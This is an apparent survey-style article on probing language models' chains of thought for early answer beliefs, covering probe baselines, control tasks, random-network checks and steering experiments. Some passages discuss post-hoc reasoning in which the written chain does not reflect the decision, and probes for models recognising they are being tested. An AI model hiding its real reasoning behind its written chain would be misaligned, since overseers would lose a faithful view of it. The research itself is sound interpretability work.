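The final answer is a questionable label for training a probe. If a model leans towards A for half the chain and then switches to B, a probe that correctly reads A from the early tokens counts as wrong. In practice, nobody knows which answer the model leaned towards at those tokens, so there is no perfect label to use instead.

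Sosis tried using the forced answers as labels, so that a probe would learn to predict, from the activation at a token, what the model would answer if forced to at that point. These probes had lower error than the earlier ones, sometimes much lower. When plotted over the chain, their predictions for different questions formed two separate groups in the first sentence, and the groups merged quite suddenly later on. It looked as if the models started with an answer and then revised it.

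The pattern came mostly from a preference for certain letters. Without a chain of thought, the 0.5B model chose C on 74% of questions, B on the rest, and never A. Shuffling the options did not remove the preference. The larger models were less biased, but when they were forced to answer, the letter they favoured sometimes depended on how many sentences they had written.

A probe can use these biases to predict the model's answer without any information about the problem. Suppose a model answers C 60% of the time when it has to answer after the first sentence, and B 60% of the time after the second. A probe that detects which sentence a token belongs to will be right 60% of the time, well above chance, and its predictions will change at the sentence boundary as though the model had changed its mind. When Sosis trained the probes on a subset of the data without these biases, the effect largely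 disappeared.

This mistake is easy to make in any study of beliefs that change over time, because position in the text changes too. A fair baseline for such a probe is a guess based only on position and the letters the model picks most often, which can be right much more often than one time in three.

Sosis found the overall result somewhat surprising, since anticipating the future should help a model predict text. Sosis suggests that the ability may appear only in larger models, or that the questions and methods may have been unsuitable for finding it. Sosis also suggests that the chains in this experiment faithfully recorded all of the models' reasoning. That is a plausible reading of the forced answers, but the probes support it less because they set only a lower limit on what the models knew.

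### A larger chat model

In a follow-up project, another researcher tested the first explanation on Gemma-3-27B, a chat model almost twice the size of Sosis's largest model. The project used 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, with one right and one wrong option for each question. The right option was A for exactly half the questions, so always guessing the same letter would score 50%.

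The reasoning chains averaged 260 tokens, and the probes read the last 100. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens, then rose slowly, and reached Gemma's own accuracy only in the last 10. A second prompt told the model to decide on an answer first and then work out a probability for it. With this prompt the model wrote its answer earlier and, as expected, the probes could decode it earlier.

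This makes it less likely that Sosis's models were simply too small. It does not test the effect of reasoning training, because Gemma-3-27B had none either. These probes also had to predict the correct answer, whereas Sosis's had to predict the model's own answer. Gemma answered 86% of the questions correctly, so a probe that read its choices perfectly would score only 86%, and it would be marked wrong whenever it detected an early belief in a wrong answer.

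The sample was also small, with only 500 independent chains, while each activation contains about 5,000 numbers. A probe trained on so few examples can easily learn accidental patterns, and the usual remedy, penalising large weights, can also hide a weak signal.

### What the models do hold while they calculate

A model without a belief about its final answer may still represent other things as it reasons. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for intermediate results in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. One of their problems is

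A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After seeing three examples, the model copies out both equations and writes "B = 5". It then repeats the equation for A, puts 5 in place of B, and finishes with "A = 6". All problems of one type have this format and differ only in their letters, numbers and signs, so Kudo and colleagues could train a separate probe for each variable at each token position and layer. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no equation appeared in both sets.

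Before the chain began, the best probe in Qwen2.5-7B was right about A only 17.9% of the time. In five of the other models the figure was 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. For B, which takes a single addition, the best probe was right 50.5% of the time. During the chain, both figures rose to 100%.

The probes first passed 90% for B in the equation "B = 5", and for A in the last equation, "A = 6". Once the model had written "B = 5", only one small addition remained, but the probes still could not reliably decode A during the next two equations. All nine models showed this pattern. They seem to work out each result only when they need to write it.

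These probes could detect a value when the model had one. In a simpler type of problem, the question states B directly, as in "B = 2", and a probe could read it perfectly before the chain began. The probes' failure to find the value of A is therefore harder to blame on the method than Sosis's results are. Some problems also included an equation irrelevant to the question, and the probes never decoded its result more than 44% of the time, so the models apparently did not work out everything they could.

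When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, the probe had often found the right one at an earlier token. Kudo and colleagues do not know why the model then went wrong. But these cases show that even on simple arithmetic, a model can represent something that does not appear in its written reasoning.

Kudo and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out where the final answer comes from. They ran a model on one problem, saved its activations, and inserted some of them into a run on another problem. If the model then gave the first problem's answer, the inserted activations had carried the information that decided it. The researchers could change the final answer by replacing activations in the chain of thought, but not in the question. The later parts of the chain had the most influence, and each step depended mainly on the one before it.

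So the models did not answer by retrieving a result they had stored while reading the question. They may still have formed an early estimate and then relied on the written result instead, but such an estimate would fail the requirement that a belief be used. Kudo and colleagues deliberately did not study whether the model's state before the chain influences what it writes in the chain.

### The same delay in models with reasoning training

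Late answers also appear in models with reasoning training. Xu and colleagues tested two such models, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with reinforcement learning on the test tasks. They expected the second model to show the most planning, because it had been trained on the tasks and wrote much shorter, more decisive chains.

Their probe was a small neural network that read the activation at a single token and chose among 20 possible answers. In the digit-counting task, Qwen3-32B showed the same delay as the 7B model, whose answer became decodable only after the last digit. The probe was right 51% of the time after the second-to-last digit and 94% after the last.

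In another task, the model is given a list of arrows between points and has to determine whether two of the points lie on the same loop. Here too, the answer became decodable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

Xu and colleagues also tested how much of the coming text the model anticipated. For the 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy was generally lower for later tokens. The total length of the chain was mostly unpredictable from its first tokens, except in the digit-counting task, where a model can estimate the length from the number of digits in the question without planning its reasoning.

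By contrast, the final answers to knowledge questions, from CommonsenseQA and the general exam MMLU, could be partly decoded within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues used this to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. With a strict threshold, it skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of the MMLU questions, but on none of the digit-counting problems. Its average accuracy across all tasks hardly changed, so the early signal was useful.

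On almost every task, though, this early signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the signal is a vague impression of the answer rather than a plan. They may be right, but the comparison favours the direct answer, because a model answering directly can use the activations of every earlier token, while the probe uses those of only one.

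### Problems that need to be worked out in writing

Most of these failures to find an early answer come from problems the models could not solve without writing out their reasoning. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B got 1.5% of the GSM8K problems right. The models Xu and colleagues tested were near chance on the digit-counting and loop problems without a chain of thought. Kudo and colleagues designed their arithmetic problems to require a chain of thought.

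In such cases there may be no early answer to find. Even a model that kept track of everything it had worked out would have no information about the final answer until the last step. The results are good evidence that models do not solve these problems in advance, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model tracks its leaning on a question where it could have one from the start.

Inability explains only part of Sosis's result. The 14B model got 49.3% right without a chain. If it either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the three options, it must have known the answer to about a quarter of the questions:

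0.24 + 0.76 × ⅓ ≈ 0.493

A sensitive probe should have found some sign of those answers before the model began to reason, but Sosis's probes found almost none. The follow-up didn't report Gemma-3-27B's accuracy without a chain of thought, so it is unclear how much a probe could have found before that model began to reason.

Sosis's brief trial on CommonsenseQA gives a stronger reason to doubt the probes. They did even worse there than on the maths problems, and largely failed even at the end of the chain, when the model was about to name its choice. They should have done best on this dataset, because when the models were forced to answer early, they often gave the option they would later choose. Sosis suspects the probes failed because these chains rarely state the answer as explicitly as the maths chains do.

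Other probes have succeeded on questions that models can answer more directly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that chat models had often settled on an answer before they began to reason. Boppana and colleagues studied the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with an attention probe, which can combine information from many tokens. On an easy question about a historical term, the probe was over 90% confident of the model's answer before the reasoning began.

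## What a probe result shows, and what a failed probe does not show

Sosis's probes and the attention probe that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 were of different types and were applied to different models. Any comparison of their results has to consider two kinds of error, because a probe can succeed when the model holds no belief about its answer and can fail when the model does hold one.

### Two kinds of probe

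A single-token probe takes the activation h at token t and assigns a probability to each answer option:

p = softmax(A hₜ + b)

The table A has one row of weights per option, b has one number per option, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b on chains whose final answers the researcher knows. A Qwen3.5-4B activation has 2,560 numbers, so a probe for three options has 7,683 adjustable numbers.

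An attention probe has an extra vector, q, which scores every token so far. In its simplest form,

wₛ = exp(q · hₛ) / Σᵣ exp(q · hᵣ)

p = softmax(A Σₛ wₛhₛ + b)

where both sums run over the tokens up to t. Suppose that only one token in a hundred carries the answer. A plain average would give that token 1% of the weight. If q scores it 5 points above the others, it gets 60%. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes on chains cut off at random points, so that one probe could follow the answer through chains of any length.

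A single-token linear probe misses whatever the model keeps at other tokens and retrieves through attention. It also misses anything that can't be read linearly from the activation. For example, suppose an activation encodes two yes-or-no facts, and the answer is A if they agree and B if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting linear probe always gives A and B 50% each, even though the activation determines the answer. An attention probe covers more tokens, but it scores each one separately and averages the scores, so it can still miss an answer that depends on how the tokens combine. Because it reads the whole text, it also has more chances to pick up cues unrelated to a belief.

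### When the probe does the work

The tokens so far determine a model's activations, and the activations usually preserve most of the information in the tokens. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all of it, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could extract the pens problem from the activations and do the arithmetic itself. A probe's success is therefore informative only if the probe is too weak to do this.

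Hewitt and Liang invented the *control task* to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using activations from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can therefore get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

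| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost equally well on the real labels. The control task shows that the large probe could have scored nearly as well by memorising words. Testing on new sentences does not catch such memorisation, because the same words appear in them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used real structure or a shortcut.

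Control tasks have their critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look nothing like language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer description, even if its final accuracy is high.

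A probe trained on a chain of thought can often score well by learning only where in the text each activation came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to test for this. Its probes predicted whether patching an activation from a chain of thought into a model would recover the answer, which happened more often for activations from early in the chain. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by working out the position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These probes had therefore learned more than an activation's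 position in the chain. The shuffled control would also have revealed the letter bias that misled Sosis for a time, because that signal depended on which sentence a token was in.

### What random weights already provide

Another check is to run the same probe on a randomly initialised model, as Hewitt and Liang also did. A linear probe labelled words with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's trained second layer. Random layers scramble their input but do not erase it, so the probe could still recognise the words. Although the accuracies were nearly equal, selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the trained layer did offer something beyond word identity.

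*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in them. This result came from not correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper reproduces the effect with 300 film reviews and a randomly initialised BERT, an early transformer. Some of the network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes those correlations. The correction does not help when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the effect found in a random network, so the paper recommends testing against random networks directly.

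Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to pick out the tokens that activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. But features in the random copies mostly responded to a single word, such as "trainers", at every layer, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of words.

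Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on isolating known concepts in single features (0.69 against 0.72). On artificial data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation. These results weaken the evidence from Levinson's search for belief states in Gemma, which started from autoencoder features.

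*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls decodable information *emergent* only if the trained weights provide more of it than random weights in the same architecture. Some findings pass this test easily. For example, the Othello probes made far more errors on a random network than on the trained one.

A researcher can feed a trained model's chains of thought to a network with random weights, which could not write sensible ones itself. If a probe predicts the answers as well from the random network as from the trained model, the probe is probably using the text. Even a much better result on the trained model shows only that training made the answers easier for a probe to read.

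### Clues in the text

A random network extracts little information from text, so a simpler baseline is a classifier that sees only the words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) required one of its probes to beat a classifier based on word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. It compared its probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens, and also tried random directions with the same statistics as the trained probes.

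When a probe is meant to detect a belief about the answer, the text-only baseline should try to solve the problem. If the correct option is usually the longest, or a few keywords are enough to answer a question, a probe may learn to predict the answer from these cues without detecting any choice by the model. Boppana and colleagues compared their probes with a language model that read the same partial chain, but they told it to reply "N/A" if the chain had not yet indicated an answer. Their baseline therefore measures what the chain has disclosed, and doesn't rule out that a probe predicts the answer from the question.

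A better test is to run the probe on problems the model gets wrong. There, a probe that works out the answer itself will tend to predict the correct answer, while one that detects the model's choice will predict the wrong answer the model is about to give.

### How a probe can miss a belief

The simplest reason for a probe's failure is that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Sosis read one token at a time in the middle layer. In DeepSeek-R1, single-token probes scored near chance where attention probes succeeded.

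The belief may also have a form that the probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. The simpler probe was right 89.0% of the time, and a neural network with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time. With settings chosen to discourage memorisation, the network was still more accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0%. The simpler probe had apparently missed some of the information that was there. Sosis also tried a small neural network, but it made little difference, so this explanation is less likely for that result. However, such a probe needs more data to learn a complicated code, so its failure is not conclusive either.

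Wrong labels can hide a belief that a probe could otherwise detect. Suppose a model always favours one of three options halfway through its chain, and a probe could read this preference perfectly. If the preference matches the final answer in 60% of chains, a probe trained on final answers will score 60%. If it matches in only a third of them, the probe will score no better than chance, and more data will not help, because the final answers carry no information about the earlier preference. Such a probe can detect an early belief only to the extent that the belief predicts the final answer, so it is worst at detecting beliefs that change, which are the ones that would show tracking.

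Finally, the probe may fail to train, as happened to Han and colleagues in a study that shows several of these problems at once.

### Reading the next word instead of the answer

Han and colleagues wanted to know whether answer probes detect a decision or only the name the model is about to write. They created DecisionDepth, a task in which the model has to follow rules to pick one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 problems with its reasoning mode off but a prompt asking for written reasoning.

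The researchers kept the correct chains in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. They took the activation at the token just before that wrong name and trained two copies of the same small probe on it. One had to predict the candidate named next and the other the final answer. The probe gives candidate k the score

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ)

where x is the activation, aₖ is the model's own representation of the candidate, and U and V reduce each of them to four numbers.

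The final answer and the next name need different baselines. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in K. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would predict the next name correctly one time in K − 1. Averaged over the problems, the baselines are 0.186 for the final answer and 0.234 for the next name.

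| Model and task | Next candidate (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the probe for the next candidate beats its baseline by 0.732 and the probe for the final answer beats its baseline by 0.035, a difference of about 0.70. The result for the BIG-bench logic puzzles is weaker evidence. Only 61 chains met the original condition, so Han and colleagues used a larger set in which the model had sometimes already named the answer.

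In layers 20 to 28 of the 32, probes scored at least 0.906 on the next candidate and at most 0.212 on the final answer. The next candidate's advantage was therefore not limited to the last layer, where it might have arisen only because that layer produces the next token. At layer 16, probes could read neither.

The final answer did become readable just before the model wrote it. The probe's score for identifying it was 0.182 sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the mention, the score had fallen to 0.389. Sosis's probes peaked in much the same way, and such a peak is not evidence of a decision.

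### Was the probe sensitive enough?

A score of 0.221 could mean that the activation held almost nothing about the final answer, or that the probe was bad at finding it. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the right candidate's representation to each activation, then retrained the probe. With the signal at full strength, the probe scored 0.975. It scored 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at about a thirtieth, still above the 0.221 it scored with no planted signal. If Qwen3.5-4B represents its answer in this form, the signal is therefore very weak. The limit is looser for Llama, because its unplanted score of 0.240 lies between the scores for a thirtieth and a tenth. On the logic puzzles, the probe could not detect a signal planted at a tenth of full strength, so its failure to find the answer there is only weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

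The check could miss an answer that the model represents in a different direction from the one the researchers chose. Larger probes might find it. Han and colleagues tried four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, on activations from before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training problems rose with probe size from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new problems never exceeded 0.193, so the larger probes only memorised more. The researchers did not repeat this test at the tokens before a wrong name, where the main result comes from.

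Another experiment tested whether a probe could read the model's coming answer at the end of the prompt on MMLU questions. The probe detected an answer planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2% of the time, but it predicted the model's real answer only 26.6% of the time, with chance at 25%. This null result seems well supported, but it covers only one token, one layer and one prompt, and another probe gave a very different result on the same kind of question.

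### The counterexample

In the follow-up, Han and colleagues used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and an attention probe that covered the whole chain so far. They applied the probe at points where the model would mention an option letter within the next 64 tokens and the first one it mentioned was not its final answer. At layer 22, averaged over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter exceeded the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter by 0.230, and the probe for the final answer exceeded it by 0.628. The results at layer 31 were similar.

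These probes' predictions seem to depend on more than the text. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe was already 0.402 above its baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. If the probe had worked out the answers independently of the model, it would have predicted the correct answer more often than the model's wrong one.

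The sizes of the two margins are harder to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain, while the next letter keeps changing. One correct guess about the final answer counts at every token, but even the best single guess for each question would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time. The gap between the margins therefore does not measure how much information the model holds about the final answer and the next letter.

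To find out why the order had reversed, Han and colleagues planned to test both models on both tasks with the new method.

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid result | Final answer easier to read (exploratory) |
| Qwen3-8B | No valid result | Final answer easier to read |

On DecisionDepth, the attention probes for the next candidate did not train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved on their own training data. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three training runs at each layer ended with a larger error than it began with. But a much simpler probe scored 0.966 when reading the next candidate from Qwen3.5-4B in chains written without the reasoning mode. The information was very easy to find in that setting, so the attention probes' failure is weak evidence that the information was missing.

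The result for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU is exploratory because some of its probes failed an earlier training check, and the researchers then wrote new rules that let them continue. At layer 19, the final answer led the other target by 0.356. At layer 27, one of the three final-answer probes failed to improve on its validation data, so the average for that layer is unreliable. On the 415 questions that both models answered, the difference between the two targets was almost the same for each model.

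If the exploratory result holds, the order reversed within a single model, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The task, the probe, the chosen tokens and the reasoning mode remain possible explanations.

The task is a plausible cause, but the comparison is too incomplete to confirm this. A model can hardly work out a DecisionDepth answer before it has followed the rules, whereas it can often answer MMLU questions immediately because many of them only require recalling facts.

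Han and colleagues also ran the comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with a probe limited to the last 64 tokens. The probe again predicted the next option much better than the final one, but a control failed. With shuffled labels, the probe still predicted the next option 42.6% of the time instead of the expected 33.3%, because models tend to discuss the options in order. The researchers therefore don't count this result as support.

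### Interventions that settled little

Han and colleagues then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering its activations in the direction that should make their probe favour another candidate. As a check, they first steered at the point where the model was about to give its answer, and the answer did not change in any of 400 problems. Steering failed even where it should have worked, so its failures elsewhere are not evidence about the model.

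In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the whole layer-20 activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place in the chain. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. This fits the idea that the activation carried the next name but not the decision. However, an activation just before a name has to contain that name, so the first result was close to guaranteed. The researchers also had not decided in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no change.

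### Do the instruments bound one another?

Sosis treated resampling and forced answering as rough upper limits on what a model could know about its coming answer, and probes as a lower limit. The argument for resampling is sound if the chains are sampled in the same way. The text so far fixes the activations, so no probe can do better on average than someone who knew the true chance of each answer from that point:

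accuracy of any probe ≤ average of maxₐ P(answer a | text so far)

If 70% of continuations end in A, the best possible guess is right 70% of the time. This resampling limit is only rough for Sosis's probes, because they had to predict chains written without randomness, while the resampled continuations had some. Without randomness, the question alone determines the whole chain, so the strict limit is 100%. Even a strict limit would only describe how predictable the answer is, so high agreement between continuations is compatible with a belief but is not evidence of one.

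A probe can be more accurate than forced answering, even though the interrupted model can draw on all its layers and all earlier tokens. In the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Boppana and colleagues found that probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, while forced answers did not improve. They suggest that the interrupting prompt puts the model in a situation unlike its normal writing. The probe has also been trained on many partial chains labelled with their final answers, while the model has had no similar training in answering partway through.

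*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in strong models that were given part of a weaker model's incorrect reasoning. The strong models often went back and corrected the error when they could continue reasoning, but often repeated the weaker model's wrong answer when they had to answer at once. A forced answer can therefore differ from the one the model would have reached if it had continued.

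A forced answer can also overstate what the model believed before the interruption. The interrupting prompt gives the model a few more tokens to process, and the model may use them to work out an answer it had not yet reached. Because a forced answer can overstate or understate the model's belief, it is not a strict upper or lower bound.

A probe that beats its baselines sets a lower limit on the information in the activations, but not on belief, because that information may be about a cue in the text or the next word.

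### What a credible result must report

A credible positive result needs a probe tested on questions it has not seen, with the layer chosen on separate data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness* trained 480 probes, chose the best for each of six datasets on one test, and then checked those six on others. Choosing and reporting on the same test would have favoured probes that scored well by chance. Researchers should report how much better the probe predicts than baselines using the words alone, position, or a random network fed the same chains. They should also report how well the same kind of probe predicts the next candidate at the same tokens, and what the answer probe predicts when the model is wrong. Qwen3-8B's result is persuasive mainly because of that last check. To show that the model uses the belief, researchers also need a successful intervention.

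For a null result to be credible, researchers must first show that there could have been something to find, for example by reporting how often the model answers correctly without a chain of thought. They should show that the probe trained, that it can recover a weak planted signal or a variable the model is known to represent, and that wider or nonlinear probes fail too. They should also state how large a signal the data cannot rule out. For example, Han and colleagues' main test used 353 chains, and its result is compatible with an accuracy of up to about 26% on the final answer.

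By this standard, Kudo and colleagues' null result is strong for arithmetic. Sosis's null result is weaker because, although the probes clearly trained, nobody has shown that they could have detected a slight leaning in the middle of a chain.

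## Changing the internal state to see whether the answer follows

Even a probe that passes every check may be reading information that the model never uses. Suppose a later layer chooses between "yes" and "no" by computing a score u · h, where h is the activation and u is a fixed list of weights. A probe finds a direction v along which the activations for the two answers differ. Moving the activation by αv changes the score by

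u · (h + αv) − u · h = α (u · v)

If u and v are at right angles, the change is zero, however well v predicts the answer. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

### Steering and patching

Steering makes this change by adding a multiple of a chosen vector during generation:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. A positive α then pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

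A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a model that can only guess on yes-or-no questions changes its answer about half the time. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random vector r that has the same length as v, so the push is equally large, and is at right angles to v (r · v = 0), so it contains no part of v. If v flips many more answers than r, general damage can't explain the difference.

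Patching, as in Kudo and colleagues' study, replaces an activation with one from another run. The model did produce the new activation, but patching it in transfers everything it encodes along with the feature under study. This is why Han and colleagues' swaps could change the next name in the text while revealing little about the decision.

### An answer before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues steered five chat models that had no reasoning training: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, which required them to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), check conclusions about the order of three objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers shuffled the option letters and trained the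 probe to predict "yes" or "no", so the probe could not rely on a model's preference for one letter.

The probe was the vector v, computed at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues scored each new question by how closely its activation matched the direction of v. They report the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 1.000 on anachronisms, 0.998 on social judgements and 0.961 on sport, but 0.778 on logical deduction.

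The probe must have predicted some of the model's mistakes, not just detected the right answer from clues in the question. The labels were the model's own answers, and after reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B got 13% of the anachronism questions wrong. A probe that detected only the right answer, even perfectly, would have an AUC of roughly 0.9, which is lower than this probe's.

The probe could still be detecting a feature of the question that later decides the answer, rather than a choice the model has already made. Cox and colleagues looked up which words each direction makes more likely. Most were noise, but "impossible" appeared for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social judgements. The researchers think the probes detect general concepts like these, which settle the answer in context, rather than a stored yes or no.

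### How steering changed the answers

Cox and colleagues then added v at every token the model generated, always pushing a right answer towards the wrong one. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than the random vectors did, in most cases by a wide margin. The paper plots the flip rates without listing them. The random vectors also flipped many answers, with a rate that generally levelled off near 50%, as expected from guessing. The difference between v and the random vectors was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which the random vectors disturbed less.

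Another language model, GPT-5-mini, classified the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In *confabulation*, the steered model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

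Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, since the model has to choose a falsehood that fits the conclusion. But in a random sample of 200 classified cases, 47 showed only confabulation, 40 only non-entailment, and 108 both. Steering therefore often seems to have damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

Steering might also change the reasoning text, which then changes the answer. The non-entailment cases count against this, because in them the answer flips while the reasoning stays correct. However, the steering was still on when the model wrote its answer, so it may have changed the final word directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. They also altered only the activations after the one their probe had read. The experiment is good evidence that the direction v influences the answer, but not that the model relies on its state from before the reasoning.

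Changing the text gave more direct evidence about that early state. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "...", at most 20% of right answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the same answer from the question alone. But when GPT-5 rewrote the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The early answer was easiest to read on these questions, so having an early answer does not stop a model from following contrary reasoning.

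The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model with reasoning training. Its AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks, and steering hardly beat the random vectors on any of them. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning training makes the answer depend more on the text. The method may also explain the weaker results, because GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parameters. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering tests because this design requires a different technique.

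### Can the model answer without writing?

The early answers that Cox and colleagues found seem to conflict with the failures to find any in models of similar size. The simplest explanation is that an early belief appears where the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Sosis's 7B model could answer 13% of the questions without guessing or a chain of thought, by the same calculation that gave about a quarter for Sosis's 14B model. The share was close to zero in Xu and colleagues' counting and loop problems. For Qwen2.5-7B on Cox and colleagues' four yes-or-no tasks, it was between 50% and 74%, assuming "yes" and "no" are equally common, so their probes had many more early answers to detect.

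The explanation can also be tested within their study. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Task | Right without a chain of thought | Right with a chain of thought | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgements | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The tasks are in the expected order, but there are only four of them, and the sizes of the differences match the expectation less well. Sport and logical deduction have similar direct-answer accuracy and gain almost equally from a chain of thought, yet their AUCs are very different.

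Individual models fit the pattern even less well. The chain of thought helped Qwen2.5-7B most on anachronisms, raising its accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, although the probe could already predict its answers perfectly. Without a chain, it scored higher on logical deduction (78.4%) than on anachronisms, although the probe did worst on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, more than any other model, and the probe predicted its early answers there most accurately, with an AUC of 0.878.

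Part of the mismatch may come from how Cox and colleagues measured direct-answer accuracy. They removed the reasoning from both the worked examples in the prompt and the model's reply. When they left the reasoning in the examples and replaced only the model's own reasoning with "...", Qwen2.5-7B changed just 6% of its right answers about anachronisms. It may have been able to answer more of these questions without reasoning than its direct-answer accuracy of 75.2% suggests.

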